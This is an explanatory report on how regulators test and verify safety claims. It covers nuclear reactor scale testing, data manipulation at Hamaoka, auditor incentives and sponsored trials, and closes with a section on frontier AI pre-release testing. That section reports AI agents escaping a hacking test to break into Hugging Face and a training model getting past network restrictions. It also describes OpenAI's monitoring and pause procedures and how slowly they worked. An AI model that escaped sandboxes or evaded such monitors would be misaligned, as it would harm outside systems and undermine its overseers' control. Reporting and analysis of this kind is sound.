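A reactor vendor can't test safety systems by destroying a full-size reactor, the way a medical device maker can test heart valves until they wear out. It would cost far too much and could release radioactive material. Vendors therefore experiment on scaled-down models, use the results to check a computer simulation, and ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to accept what the simulation predicts for the real plant. The NRC has to judge the experiments, the simulation, and whether the experiments justify relying on the simulation for a full-size plant.

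### What the rule requires

The main rule for new kinds of safety feature is 10 CFR 50.43(e). It covers newer designs, including those with passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity instead of powered pumps. The text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, gives applicants two ways to comply. One is to show that:

- each safety feature performs as it should, through analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of these;
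- the features' effects on one another are acceptable;
- enough data exist to check the tools used for safety analysis, over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents.

The second requirement exists because safety features that work separately can still fail together. An emergency water tank, for example, may drain into the reactor only after a valve has lowered the pressure. If the valve opens too late, the tank is useless even though nothing is wrong with it.

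The third requirement is probably the most demanding. A vendor could in principle justify a single feature by analysis alone, but it still needs data to show that the analysis can be trusted. The data must also cover an "equilibrium core", the repeating mix of fresh and partly used fuel that a reactor settles into after several refuellings. Data that applied only to a brand-new core would not cover most of the plant's life.

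The other way to comply is to test a prototype plant. The eCFR defines a prototype as a plant that is similar to the standard plant in all its features and in size, but may have extra safety features to protect the public and staff during the tests. The similar size removes the problem of scale. But any extra features make the prototype slightly different from the plant customers will buy, and its operator still can't deliberately cause the worst accidents.

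### From a small rig to a full-size plant

Westinghouse took the first route with the AP600, a reactor with passive safety systems. It applied for certification in June 1992, and the NRC published its *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP600 Standard Design* more than six years later, in 1998.

Passive systems are attractive because gravity can still move water during a power cut. But the flow is harder to predict than in a pumped system, because gravity pushes much more weakly than a pump. A pump can push water through a pipe even if engineers have slightly underestimated the friction. In a passive system, a small error in the friction or the pressure could make a large difference to how much water reaches the core.

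If a pipe carrying cooling water develops a small leak, the reactor loses water and pressure. Valves then open to lower the pressure further, until water from a tank can flow in by gravity. Engineers need to know whether the core stays covered with water throughout. That depends on how steam and water move together through many pipes at once, which nobody can calculate from first principles.

Westinghouse tested individual components in separate-effects tests, then ran integral tests, which reproduce the cooling system as a whole (Friend, Wright and colleagues, 1998). It designed both to supply the data needed to validate its safety analysis codes, the programs that simulate accidents. The integral tests used one rig in Italy and another at Oregon State University. The NRC ran its own programme at Oregon State and, according to Shotkin and Kukita (1997), commissioned more tests at ROSA, a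 large facility in Japan.

| Rig | Who tested the AP600 there | Volume compared with the AP600 |
|---|---|---|
| SPES-2, Italy | Westinghouse | 1/395 |
| Oregon State University, US | Westinghouse and the NRC | 1/200 |
| ROSA, Japan | The NRC, through Japan's atomic energy institute | 1/30 |

No small rig can copy a large plant in every respect. SPES-2 matched the plant's height and operating pressure, according to an NRC document on the tests. Matching the height preserves the force that gravity exerts on a column of water. But a rig with the same height and 1/395 of the volume must be about 20 times narrower, because 20 squared is roughly 395. Each litre of water then touches about 20 times as much wall as in the plant. The metal stores heat and releases it as the pressure falls, so the rig may boil water that would have stayed liquid in the real reactor.

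The Oregon State rig was shorter than the plant and ran at low pressure. A shorter rig can be wider for the same volume, which makes the walls less important, but it changes the timing. In a rig a quarter of the plant's height, water falls from top to bottom in half the time, and engineers have to convert every measurement before comparing it with the plant.

The best response to these distortions is to use several rigs that are distorted in different ways. If a code predicts the results in all of them, its success is less likely to be due to a peculiarity of one rig.

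### Checking the simulation

An accident code divides the plant into many small volumes and calculates how mass, energy and momentum move between them. The basic equations are well established, but the code also needs approximate formulas for things like the friction between steam and water, and engineers fit many of these to experiments. A code can therefore match an experiment either because its physics is right or because someone adjusted it to match.

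One assessment on file at the NRC, of a code that simulates small leaks in the AP600, shows how a reviewer can tell these apart. The assessors reviewed the code's equations and the assumptions behind them, asked whether its approximate formulas suited this kind of accident, and compared its predictions with tests in three scaled facilities. They used a consistent method to divide up each facility in the model and to choose the code's options. Otherwise, an analyst could fit each facility with different settings and not know which to use for the plant. A separate scaling analysis considered whether the experiments were relevant to the AP600 and whether there were enough of them.

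The NRC's review guidance lets an applicant handle the remaining error either by making its best estimate of what would happen and calculating the uncertainty, or by using assumptions that make the result demonstrably conservative. The companion guide for industry, Regulatory Guide 1.203, covers methods for analysing accidents.

The first approach can use the same kind of arithmetic as a failure-free test. Suppose an analyst runs the code 59 times, choosing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and records the highest fuel temperature in each run. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the hottest run is at least as hot as 95% of all the results the code would produce. This confidence applies only to the code's results, and more runs would not account for anything in a real accident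 that the code leaves out.

### What the NRC's own tests added

According to the NRC's document on the rigs, the agency did not have to run confirmatory tests to certify the AP600, but the tests would provide additional technical bases for the decision.

ROSA's most valuable contribution was probably its size. Westinghouse's larger rig had 1/200 of the plant's volume, so the company was asking the NRC to accept an extrapolation by a factor of 200. ROSA reduced that factor to 30. This was still more than the range the experiments covered, since the largest rig was only 13 times the size of the smallest. There was some reason to trust a code that worked across all three rigs, but nobody had yet checked it over the 30-fold step from ROSA to the plant.

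The ROSA tests also involved different people and equipment. The FAA usually repeats a manufacturer's test on the manufacturer's own aircraft, which can reveal a misreported result but not a fault in the aircraft's instruments. Tests on a separate rig can reveal both. The NRC's programme at Oregon State was less independent in this respect, because Westinghouse also used the rig there, and any distortion in it would have affected both sets of results.

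Engineers reused the AP600 test data when Westinghouse designed the larger AP1000. They first drew up tables that ranked the physical processes in each kind of accident by importance. A report in the NRC's files concluded that the AP1000 tables were very similar to the AP600 ones, and that the AP600 tests covered the conditions expected in the new plant. It also found the NRC's tests at ROSA and Oregon State to be a useful source of data.

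The comparison did show that one effect could matter more in the AP1000. Late in a small-leak accident, steam rushing out through the last set of pressure-relief valves can carry water from the pipe that leads out of the reactor, and that water can no longer cool the core. The report therefore singled out this effect for closer study of how it changes with size.

The NRC later sponsored eight more tests at Oregon State, after engineers modified the rig to represent the AP1000. According to an NRC summary, these tests covered accidents beyond the design basis, which are more severe than those a plant must be designed to handle. A vendor has less reason to explore such accidents, since its application does not depend in the same way on showing that the plant would survive them. A regulator that can commission its own experiments can learn how much margin is left when the required assumptions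 are wrong.

Few regulators could easily copy this. The NRC needed access to an existing large rig in another country, staff who understood the results, and time to wait for them.

### Who checks the laboratory

An experiment with a sound design can still produce bad data. Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets quality assurance requirements for the companies that design and build reactors and for their suppliers. The agenda for one NRC review of the AP600 programme included written procedures, control of tests, measuring equipment, software, records, faults and corrective action. It also listed the contracts and quality programmes of the foreign organisations running tests for Westinghouse, and Westinghouse's audits of them.

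For the foreign laboratories, then, the NRC partly relied on an audit by the company that wanted approval. Reviewers planned to read a sample of Westinghouse's audit reports. This was a sensible use of limited staff, but they could learn from the reports only what the auditors chose to write down. The same agenda included the NRC's own schedule of audits, which would have been better protection against a careless or dishonest laboratory. The FDA's trouble with copied animal data came from laboratories at a similar distance from the regulator.

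These requirements may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its licensing rules, including those on quality assurance, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Testing the finished plant

Once a reactor is built, its operator can test the real equipment at full size. The NRC reviews the plan for these initial tests while it is still reviewing the design. The aim is to gain assurance that the plant can run as designed without endangering the public. For the AP1000, the NRC compared the plan with Regulatory Guide 1.68, its guidance on initial test programmes, and with its acceptance criteria. The staff started from the plan they had already accepted for the AP600.

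Operators raise a new reactor's power in steps and compare its behaviour with the predictions at each step. If the coolant is hotter than expected at a quarter of full power, they can investigate before the reactor holds much more heat. These tests check the code at the plant's true scale, but only for normal operation and fairly mild disturbances, so predictions for severe accidents still depend on the rig experiments.

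### When the inputs are wrong

A good simulation will give a misleading answer if someone chooses the wrong earthquake as its input. Chubu Electric Power wanted to restart reactors 3 and 4 at Hamaoka, its only nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, and first had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. In 2019 the company told Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that it would calculate 20 estimates under different conditions. In 2023 the NRA considered the company's standard figure for ground motion "generally appropriate", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*.

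Chubu Electric had manipulated the figure. In February 2025 the NRA received a tip, which Newsday attributed to a whistleblower, that the company had supplied fabricated data for years. The NRA demanded documents, and the company admitted the misconduct in December after an internal investigation. It had used a different method from the one it described and selected data that understated the risk.

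On 7 January 2026 the NRA's chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he expected the review to go "back to square one" (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped*, 2026). A week later the NRA announced that it would order a detailed report and pause the review (The Star, *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report*, 2026). After its own investigation, the NRA also accused Chubu Electric of manipulating data. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Yamanaka suspected a cover-up and that the NRA wanted to know whether executives were involved before deciding on its formal response.

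Selection of this kind could get past a technical review. Suppose that 20 honest estimates of ground motion vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20%. A company that reported only the lowest estimate would typically understate the average by about 37%, which a reviewer might well notice. If the company produced ten sets of 20 estimates and submitted the set with the lowest average, that average would be only about 7% too low. Every estimate in the set would be a genuine calculation, and nothing in the submission would look odd. A reviewer could detect the selection only by learning about the other nine sets.

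The NRA could have asked for the full history of the calculations or repeated some of them with randomly chosen inputs. It might still have missed the problem, because a company willing to misdescribe its method could also hide its records. A person who knew what had happened exposed Chubu Electric by telling the NRA.

Restarting the whole review over one bad input is severe, but many other calculations depend on that input. Engineers use the ground motion to work out the forces on buildings, pipes and safety equipment, and they may have to redo much of that work if the figure rises. The regulator has also lost its reason to believe the company's account of how it did the calculations.

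### Relying on another agency's tests

The United States has also been moving towards having the NRC rely on work already done by other parts of the government. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a faster route to approval for reactor designs that the Energy Department or the Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War) had tested and that had "demonstrated the ability to function safely". Under the order, the NRC should consider only the risks that arise from the new commercial use, not those the other departments have already addressed.

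The NRC's first step was guidance, signed that December, that let its staff observe the Energy and Defense departments' reactor safety reviews, ask questions and submit comments, according to E&E News' *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*.

In April 2026 the agency proposed adding a third way to comply with 50.43(e), separated from the other two by the word "or" (NRC, 2026). An application would qualify if it considered relevant information from a design that one of the departments had authorised and that had worked safely in tests. The applicant would also have to identify how the earlier authorisation satisfied the NRC's regulations. But on a literal reading, a company that chose this option would not have to meet the separate requirement for enough data to check its analysis tools.

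In the final rule, issued in the autumn, the NRC moved the new option of relying on an earlier authorisation to a separate paragraph, 50.43(f), and made it a way of showing what 50.43(e) already requires. The applicant must also address any change in the design, the site, the hazards or the safety assumptions since the earlier review. This is better than the proposed rule, which could have been read as letting the earlier authorisation replace the standard rather than serve as evidence that the design meets it.

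Detailed guidance followed on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and does not change the legal requirements. National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026) explained that the draft would have let the NRC adjust "the focus and depth" of its review for parts of a design that another department had examined. The draft also advised developers to plan for the NRC while still seeking the first authorisation. That could help a good deal, since a company that knows which measurements the NRC will want can install the instruments before it starts the reactor.

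### The case for and against

The best technical argument for the new route is that these demonstrations use real reactors. Many will be microreactors, small enough that the demonstration and the commercial product could be the same size, so nobody would have to extrapolate from a rig with 1/200 of the volume. There should also be plenty of candidates. The Army's Janus programme awarded up to $2.2 billion in August 2026 to five vendors that will build and operate microreactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The law firm Perkins Coie pointed out in *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026) that vendors could use data from military reactors to speed up a commercial licence for the same design.

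Supporters also argue that the traditional route is slow and expensive. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that these supporters include the Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission. In an NRC announcement, Jeremy Bowen, who runs the agency's advanced reactor office, promised to "build on that work, not repeat it." Having two agencies check the same calculation does take up scarce experts' time. The NRC expected savings from avoiding this but could not usefully estimate their size.

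Opponents mainly object that the other agencies have different aims. Beyond Nuclear (2026) and 12 other groups filed joint comments against the proposal. In Common Dreams' *Are Trump’s nuclear plans illegal?*, they recalled that the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in the 1970s, and argued that the Energy Department would bring back the same bias. They added that the armed forces routinely expose their personnel to dangers that the law protects civilians from. Other critics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department. Opponents also warned that some of the data might be classified and that military and civilian reactors might follow different standards for risk and containment.

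The groups went too far in claiming that a company could "merely submit documentation" of an earlier approval and would probably never face a detailed NRC review. The final rule does not allow that. The NRC says it has delegated nothing to the other departments and will still review each application independently. The groups also argued that the scheme violates the Atomic Energy Act, but the NRC says it has the authority to make the change.

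The concern about different standards is harder to answer. A reactor that is acceptable on a military base with trained staff, guards and no close neighbours could be unacceptable beside a hospital. The rule requires the applicant to explain what has changed, but this depends on the applicant recognising every difference that matters, and it does little about a mistake that both versions share. The FAA similarly overlooked the 737 MAX's unchanged sensors. If the first department made a wrong assumption and the company carried it into the commercial design, an order to leave old risks alone could lead the NRC to repeat the FAA's error.

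The phrase "demonstrated the ability to function safely" also overstates what a demonstration can show. If five reactors each ran for two years without core damage, the true rate of core damage could still be as high as 0.3 per reactor-year by the 3/T formula. That is 3,000 times the objective that the NRC's advisory committee proposed. A clean record from a few demonstration reactors provides almost no evidence about the risk of severe accidents. The reactors' measurements of temperature, pressure and flow are much more useful, because engineers can use them to check the codes that predict those accidents. An application based on these measurements would deserve more weight than one based on an approval and two years without an accident.

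Much will depend on whether the NRC still has people who can tell the difference. FedScoop reported that the agency was losing staff faster than usual and that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its advisory committee. A shortage of reviewers makes it more attractive to rely on another agency's work, but the NRC needs experienced reviewers to notice what that agency left out.

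## Does it matter who pays the tester?

A regulator without enough experts of its own can require a company to hire an outside auditor. But the company usually chooses and pays that auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. Boeing's delegates faced similar pressure from their employer. It is hard to tell from scandals how much this pressure distorts results, because nobody knows what an auditor paid differently would have reported. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

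### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit by a firm that they hired and paid themselves. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

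In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for 233 plants chosen at random from 473. The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits.

| | Ordinary scheme (240 plants) | Reformed scheme (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
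| Who paid | The plant | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None until late in the second year, and then without warning | A random 20% of readings, as the auditors knew |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated the measurements unannounced, testing for the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Under the ordinary scheme, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would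 pass without looking suspiciously low.

Some firms audited plants under both schemes at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The reform therefore probably didn't work only by attracting auditors who were more honest. False reporting continued under the reformed scheme, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

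About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed scheme also polluted less than those in the ordinary scheme, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary scheme account for part of this gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

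The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses each contributed, or whether central payment would work on its own. Reported pollution rose sharply under the reformed scheme when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also reported more accurately at ordinary plants soon after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients. Both patterns suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered, but neither comes from a randomised comparison.

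Duflo and colleagues argued that each part was needed for the others to work. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would continue to attract business, even with some checks.

More frequent government inspections had less effect. The researchers' policy report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gave preliminary results from a parallel experiment that raised inspections from about two to four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty.

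The audit reform appears to have been worth its cost. The researchers estimated that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. It is less clear how well the result would apply in other fields. Pollution is relatively easy to audit because a second person can repeat the measurement and compare it with a legal limit. Two years may also be too short for auditors to find ways around the new system, such as colluding with the people who recheck their work.

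### Sponsored trials of drugs and devices

Medical researchers have studied the influence of money for much longer. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

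Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results on how well the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

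The comparison most relevant to a safety regulator is the one on harms, but the review contains little evidence on it. Only four papers covered harms, and their combined ratio of 1.37 had a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93. These data are consistent with sponsorship making favourable findings on harm either much more common or less common.

Companies may pay for trials of the products they expect to do well, so these ratios do not prove that sponsorship causes the difference. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. That gap could arise because companies pay the whole cost of a trial when they are most confident in the product.

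*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) largely avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker funded alone, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial.

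Preliminary results from a broader project suggest a smaller effect. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues compared similar trials and found a ratio of odds ratios of 0.90. At that ratio, a treatment that cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20% in independently funded trials would appear to cut them by 28% in commercially funded ones. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Oostrom tracked which drug each sponsor made, while Nejstgaard and colleagues grouped all trials with commercial funding. But they point in the same direction, and both are stronger evidence than the simple comparison.

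### How an honest test can favour its sponsor

A sponsor can influence the result through its choice of comparison, without the kind of fabrication the FDA found at the Chinese device laboratories. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* cites work by Rochon and colleagues on trials that compared two drugs at unequal doses. In most of these trials, the sponsor's drug had the higher dose. Such a trial doesn't show which drug is better at comparable doses, even if every measurement is accurate.

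Researchers can also choose which outcomes to report. According to the James Lind Library, Chan and colleagues compared 274 trial protocols, submitted to a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s, with the reports that followed. Statistically significant outcomes were more likely to appear in the reports. The trial investigators denied suppressing data despite clear evidence that they had.

Finally, a company can choose what to publish. Suppose it runs ten trials of a drug that is exactly as good as its rival. The drug will come out slightly ahead in about five of them by chance. If the company publishes only those five, doctors will see only properly run trials that favour the drug. Oostrom found that selective publication explained most of the sponsorship effect, and found no sign that sponsors designed their trials differently in the ways she could measure.

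A reviewer reading one trial at a time is unlikely to notice this. The Cochrane reviewers found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said in a statement from the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect such "subtle but systematic biases".

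Preregistration makes selective reporting harder, because researchers record a trial in a public register before they know its results. Leading medical journals began to require it in 2005, and Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after that. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) also found that unregistered trials had a suspicious jump in the number of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other standards of openness were changing at the same time, so preregistration may not explain all of the improvement.

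### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Medical device manufacturers in Europe hire their own certifiers, private organisations known as notified bodies. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, to audit its quality system. In 2010, French authorities revealed that PIP had filled implants with industrial silicone.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had PIP implants removed, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, she argued that it could have detected the fraud by reviewing PIP's business records, visiting unannounced and testing the implants. This is plausible, since a company that buys the wrong silicone may have invoices for it, and a laboratory can analyse an implant taken from the shelf. But a company willing to deceive its certifier might also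 have falsified the invoices.

The first courts to hear such claims disagreed. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. German courts rejected similar claims, and Germany's highest civil court asked for a European ruling on what the law required of certifiers.

In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the directive on medical devices did not give certifiers a general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. However, a certifier had to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court accepted that certifiers exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

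The ruling left a gap, because a certifier that never tests a device or looks at an invoice is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to act. The PIP case also differs from the one in Gujarat, where the auditors themselves reported false readings. PIP, the manufacturer, committed the fraud, and TÜV Rheinland could have missed it without going easy on a client. A certifier assigned at random and paid from a pool could have missed it too if it had checked only the quality system.

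### Which remedies the evidence supports

Repeat testing has the best support. It was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, and it can expose false results whatever the reason for them. Even if 20% of readings were rechecked, as in Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten would face an 89% chance that at least one would be rechecked, assuming the checks were independent.

There is also good evidence for assigning auditors at random and paying them from pooled fees, but only in combination with repeat tests. Random assignment and pooled fees remove the auditor's reason to please a particular client. They are harder to use where an auditor needs months to understand a company, and Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments there. Concern for their reputation can also keep auditors honest when companies pay them directly, although Duflo and colleagues doubted that this was enough without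 a regulator's oversight.

Preregistration is the best remedy for selective reporting, as long as someone compares the plan with the final report, but it can't stop an auditor from inventing a reading.

The case for unannounced inspection rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when their regular auditors were coming and could have run their filters harder that day. Surprise visits make this harder, but doubling inspections had only a weak effect, which suggests that visits achieve little if no penalty follows.

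### Outside evaluators of AI models

Outside organisations that test AI models are often small and may depend on the developers for their income. Some of their staff may also own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated that each company would pay between $10 million and $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

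Their model was the first TÜV, which German entrepreneurs founded to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. TÜV Rheinland's experience with PIP makes that example less reassuring. An AI evaluator with secure funding could still miss a serious problem if its contract covered only the developer's procedures, or only a few tests on a model the developer had chosen.

The proposal would address evaluators' financial dependence on individual clients, but evaluators would still need developers to give them access to the models. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year. An AI developer with no legal duty to admit evaluators can stop inviting one whose findings it dislikes. Companies could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund.

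Repeat tests should be easier for AI than for factory smoke, since a second evaluator can run the same questions on an identical copy of the model, provided the developer keeps that version and gives the evaluator access. The developer or evaluator could also register the planned tests and pass marks beforehand and report every run. With few qualified evaluators, random assignment might mean choosing between two or three organisations, but it would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

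## What do frontier AI developers test before release, and in what stages?

Frontier AI developers do most of their pre-release testing internally, starting while the model is still in training, and outside evaluators see only a small part of it. OpenAI has described its process in some detail, mainly in documents about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. The model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The tests within these stages follow roughly the order below, though many overlap.

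| Step | What OpenAI looks for | Who sees the results | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Unauthorised access, data theft, attempts to defeat safeguards | Safety, security and research teams | Those teams |
| Before internal use | Whether the model respects limits and tells the truth about its work | OpenAI staff | OpenAI, through tests the model must pass |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the ability to do AI research | OpenAI, with a public summary at launch | OpenAI's leaders, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
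| Safeguard tests | How often an attacker can get forbidden help | OpenAI, with a public summary at launch | The same leaders |
| Outside testing | Any of the above, on terms agreed with OpenAI | The testers and OpenAI, with a public summary at launch | The same leaders |
| Limited access | Problems in use by selected organisations | OpenAI and those users | OpenAI |
| General release | Misuse and unauthorised actions | OpenAI, and business customers who ask for alerts | OpenAI, which can halt a task or ban an account |

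OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets the company's rules on dangerous capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High or Critical threshold in any of these areas needs stronger safeguards. In biology, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

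### Checks during training

A capable model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of hacking skills in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that developers need safety controls for the evaluation itself, as aircraft makers do for test flights.

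Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the training runs it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a broader system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

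Pausing by default is a good rule because staff can act without first proving that something is wrong. It may not have worked as intended on 20 September, when a model in training got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the alarm was the most serious kind, staff took much longer than the rule allowed.

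OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has also built a faster way to stop a model, which can cut off its output within 35 seconds but still requires someone to give the order.

The risks change when employees start using the model, because they may connect it to the internet, the company's messages and its code. OpenAI therefore introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and Astra had to pass them before internal use. At first, employees had only restricted access to Astra as a coding agent.

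### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without human help beyond a general goal:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and develop working ways to exploit them;
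- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

The company had reached this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests. Without waiting for proof, it paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August.

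OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Some of the company's usual tests no longer helped much with this decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, but it may have learned about some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

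The most persuasive evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a widely used browser, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. This second attack was a proper check of conformity because it tested the version people use.

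Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have relied on that finding to avoid the Critical label, but it gave more weight to its own, more worrying results.

Under the framework, OpenAI could release a Critical model if it judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It announced that judgment in the same post as the Critical designation and released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first public warning.

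OpenAI first gave Astra to selected organisations in its Daybreak programme on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In a staged medical trial, a company has to report acceptable results from the first patients before enrolling more. OpenAI, by contrast, announced the wider release before the first organisations had much time to find problems, so this step was probably a short delay rather than a real hold point.

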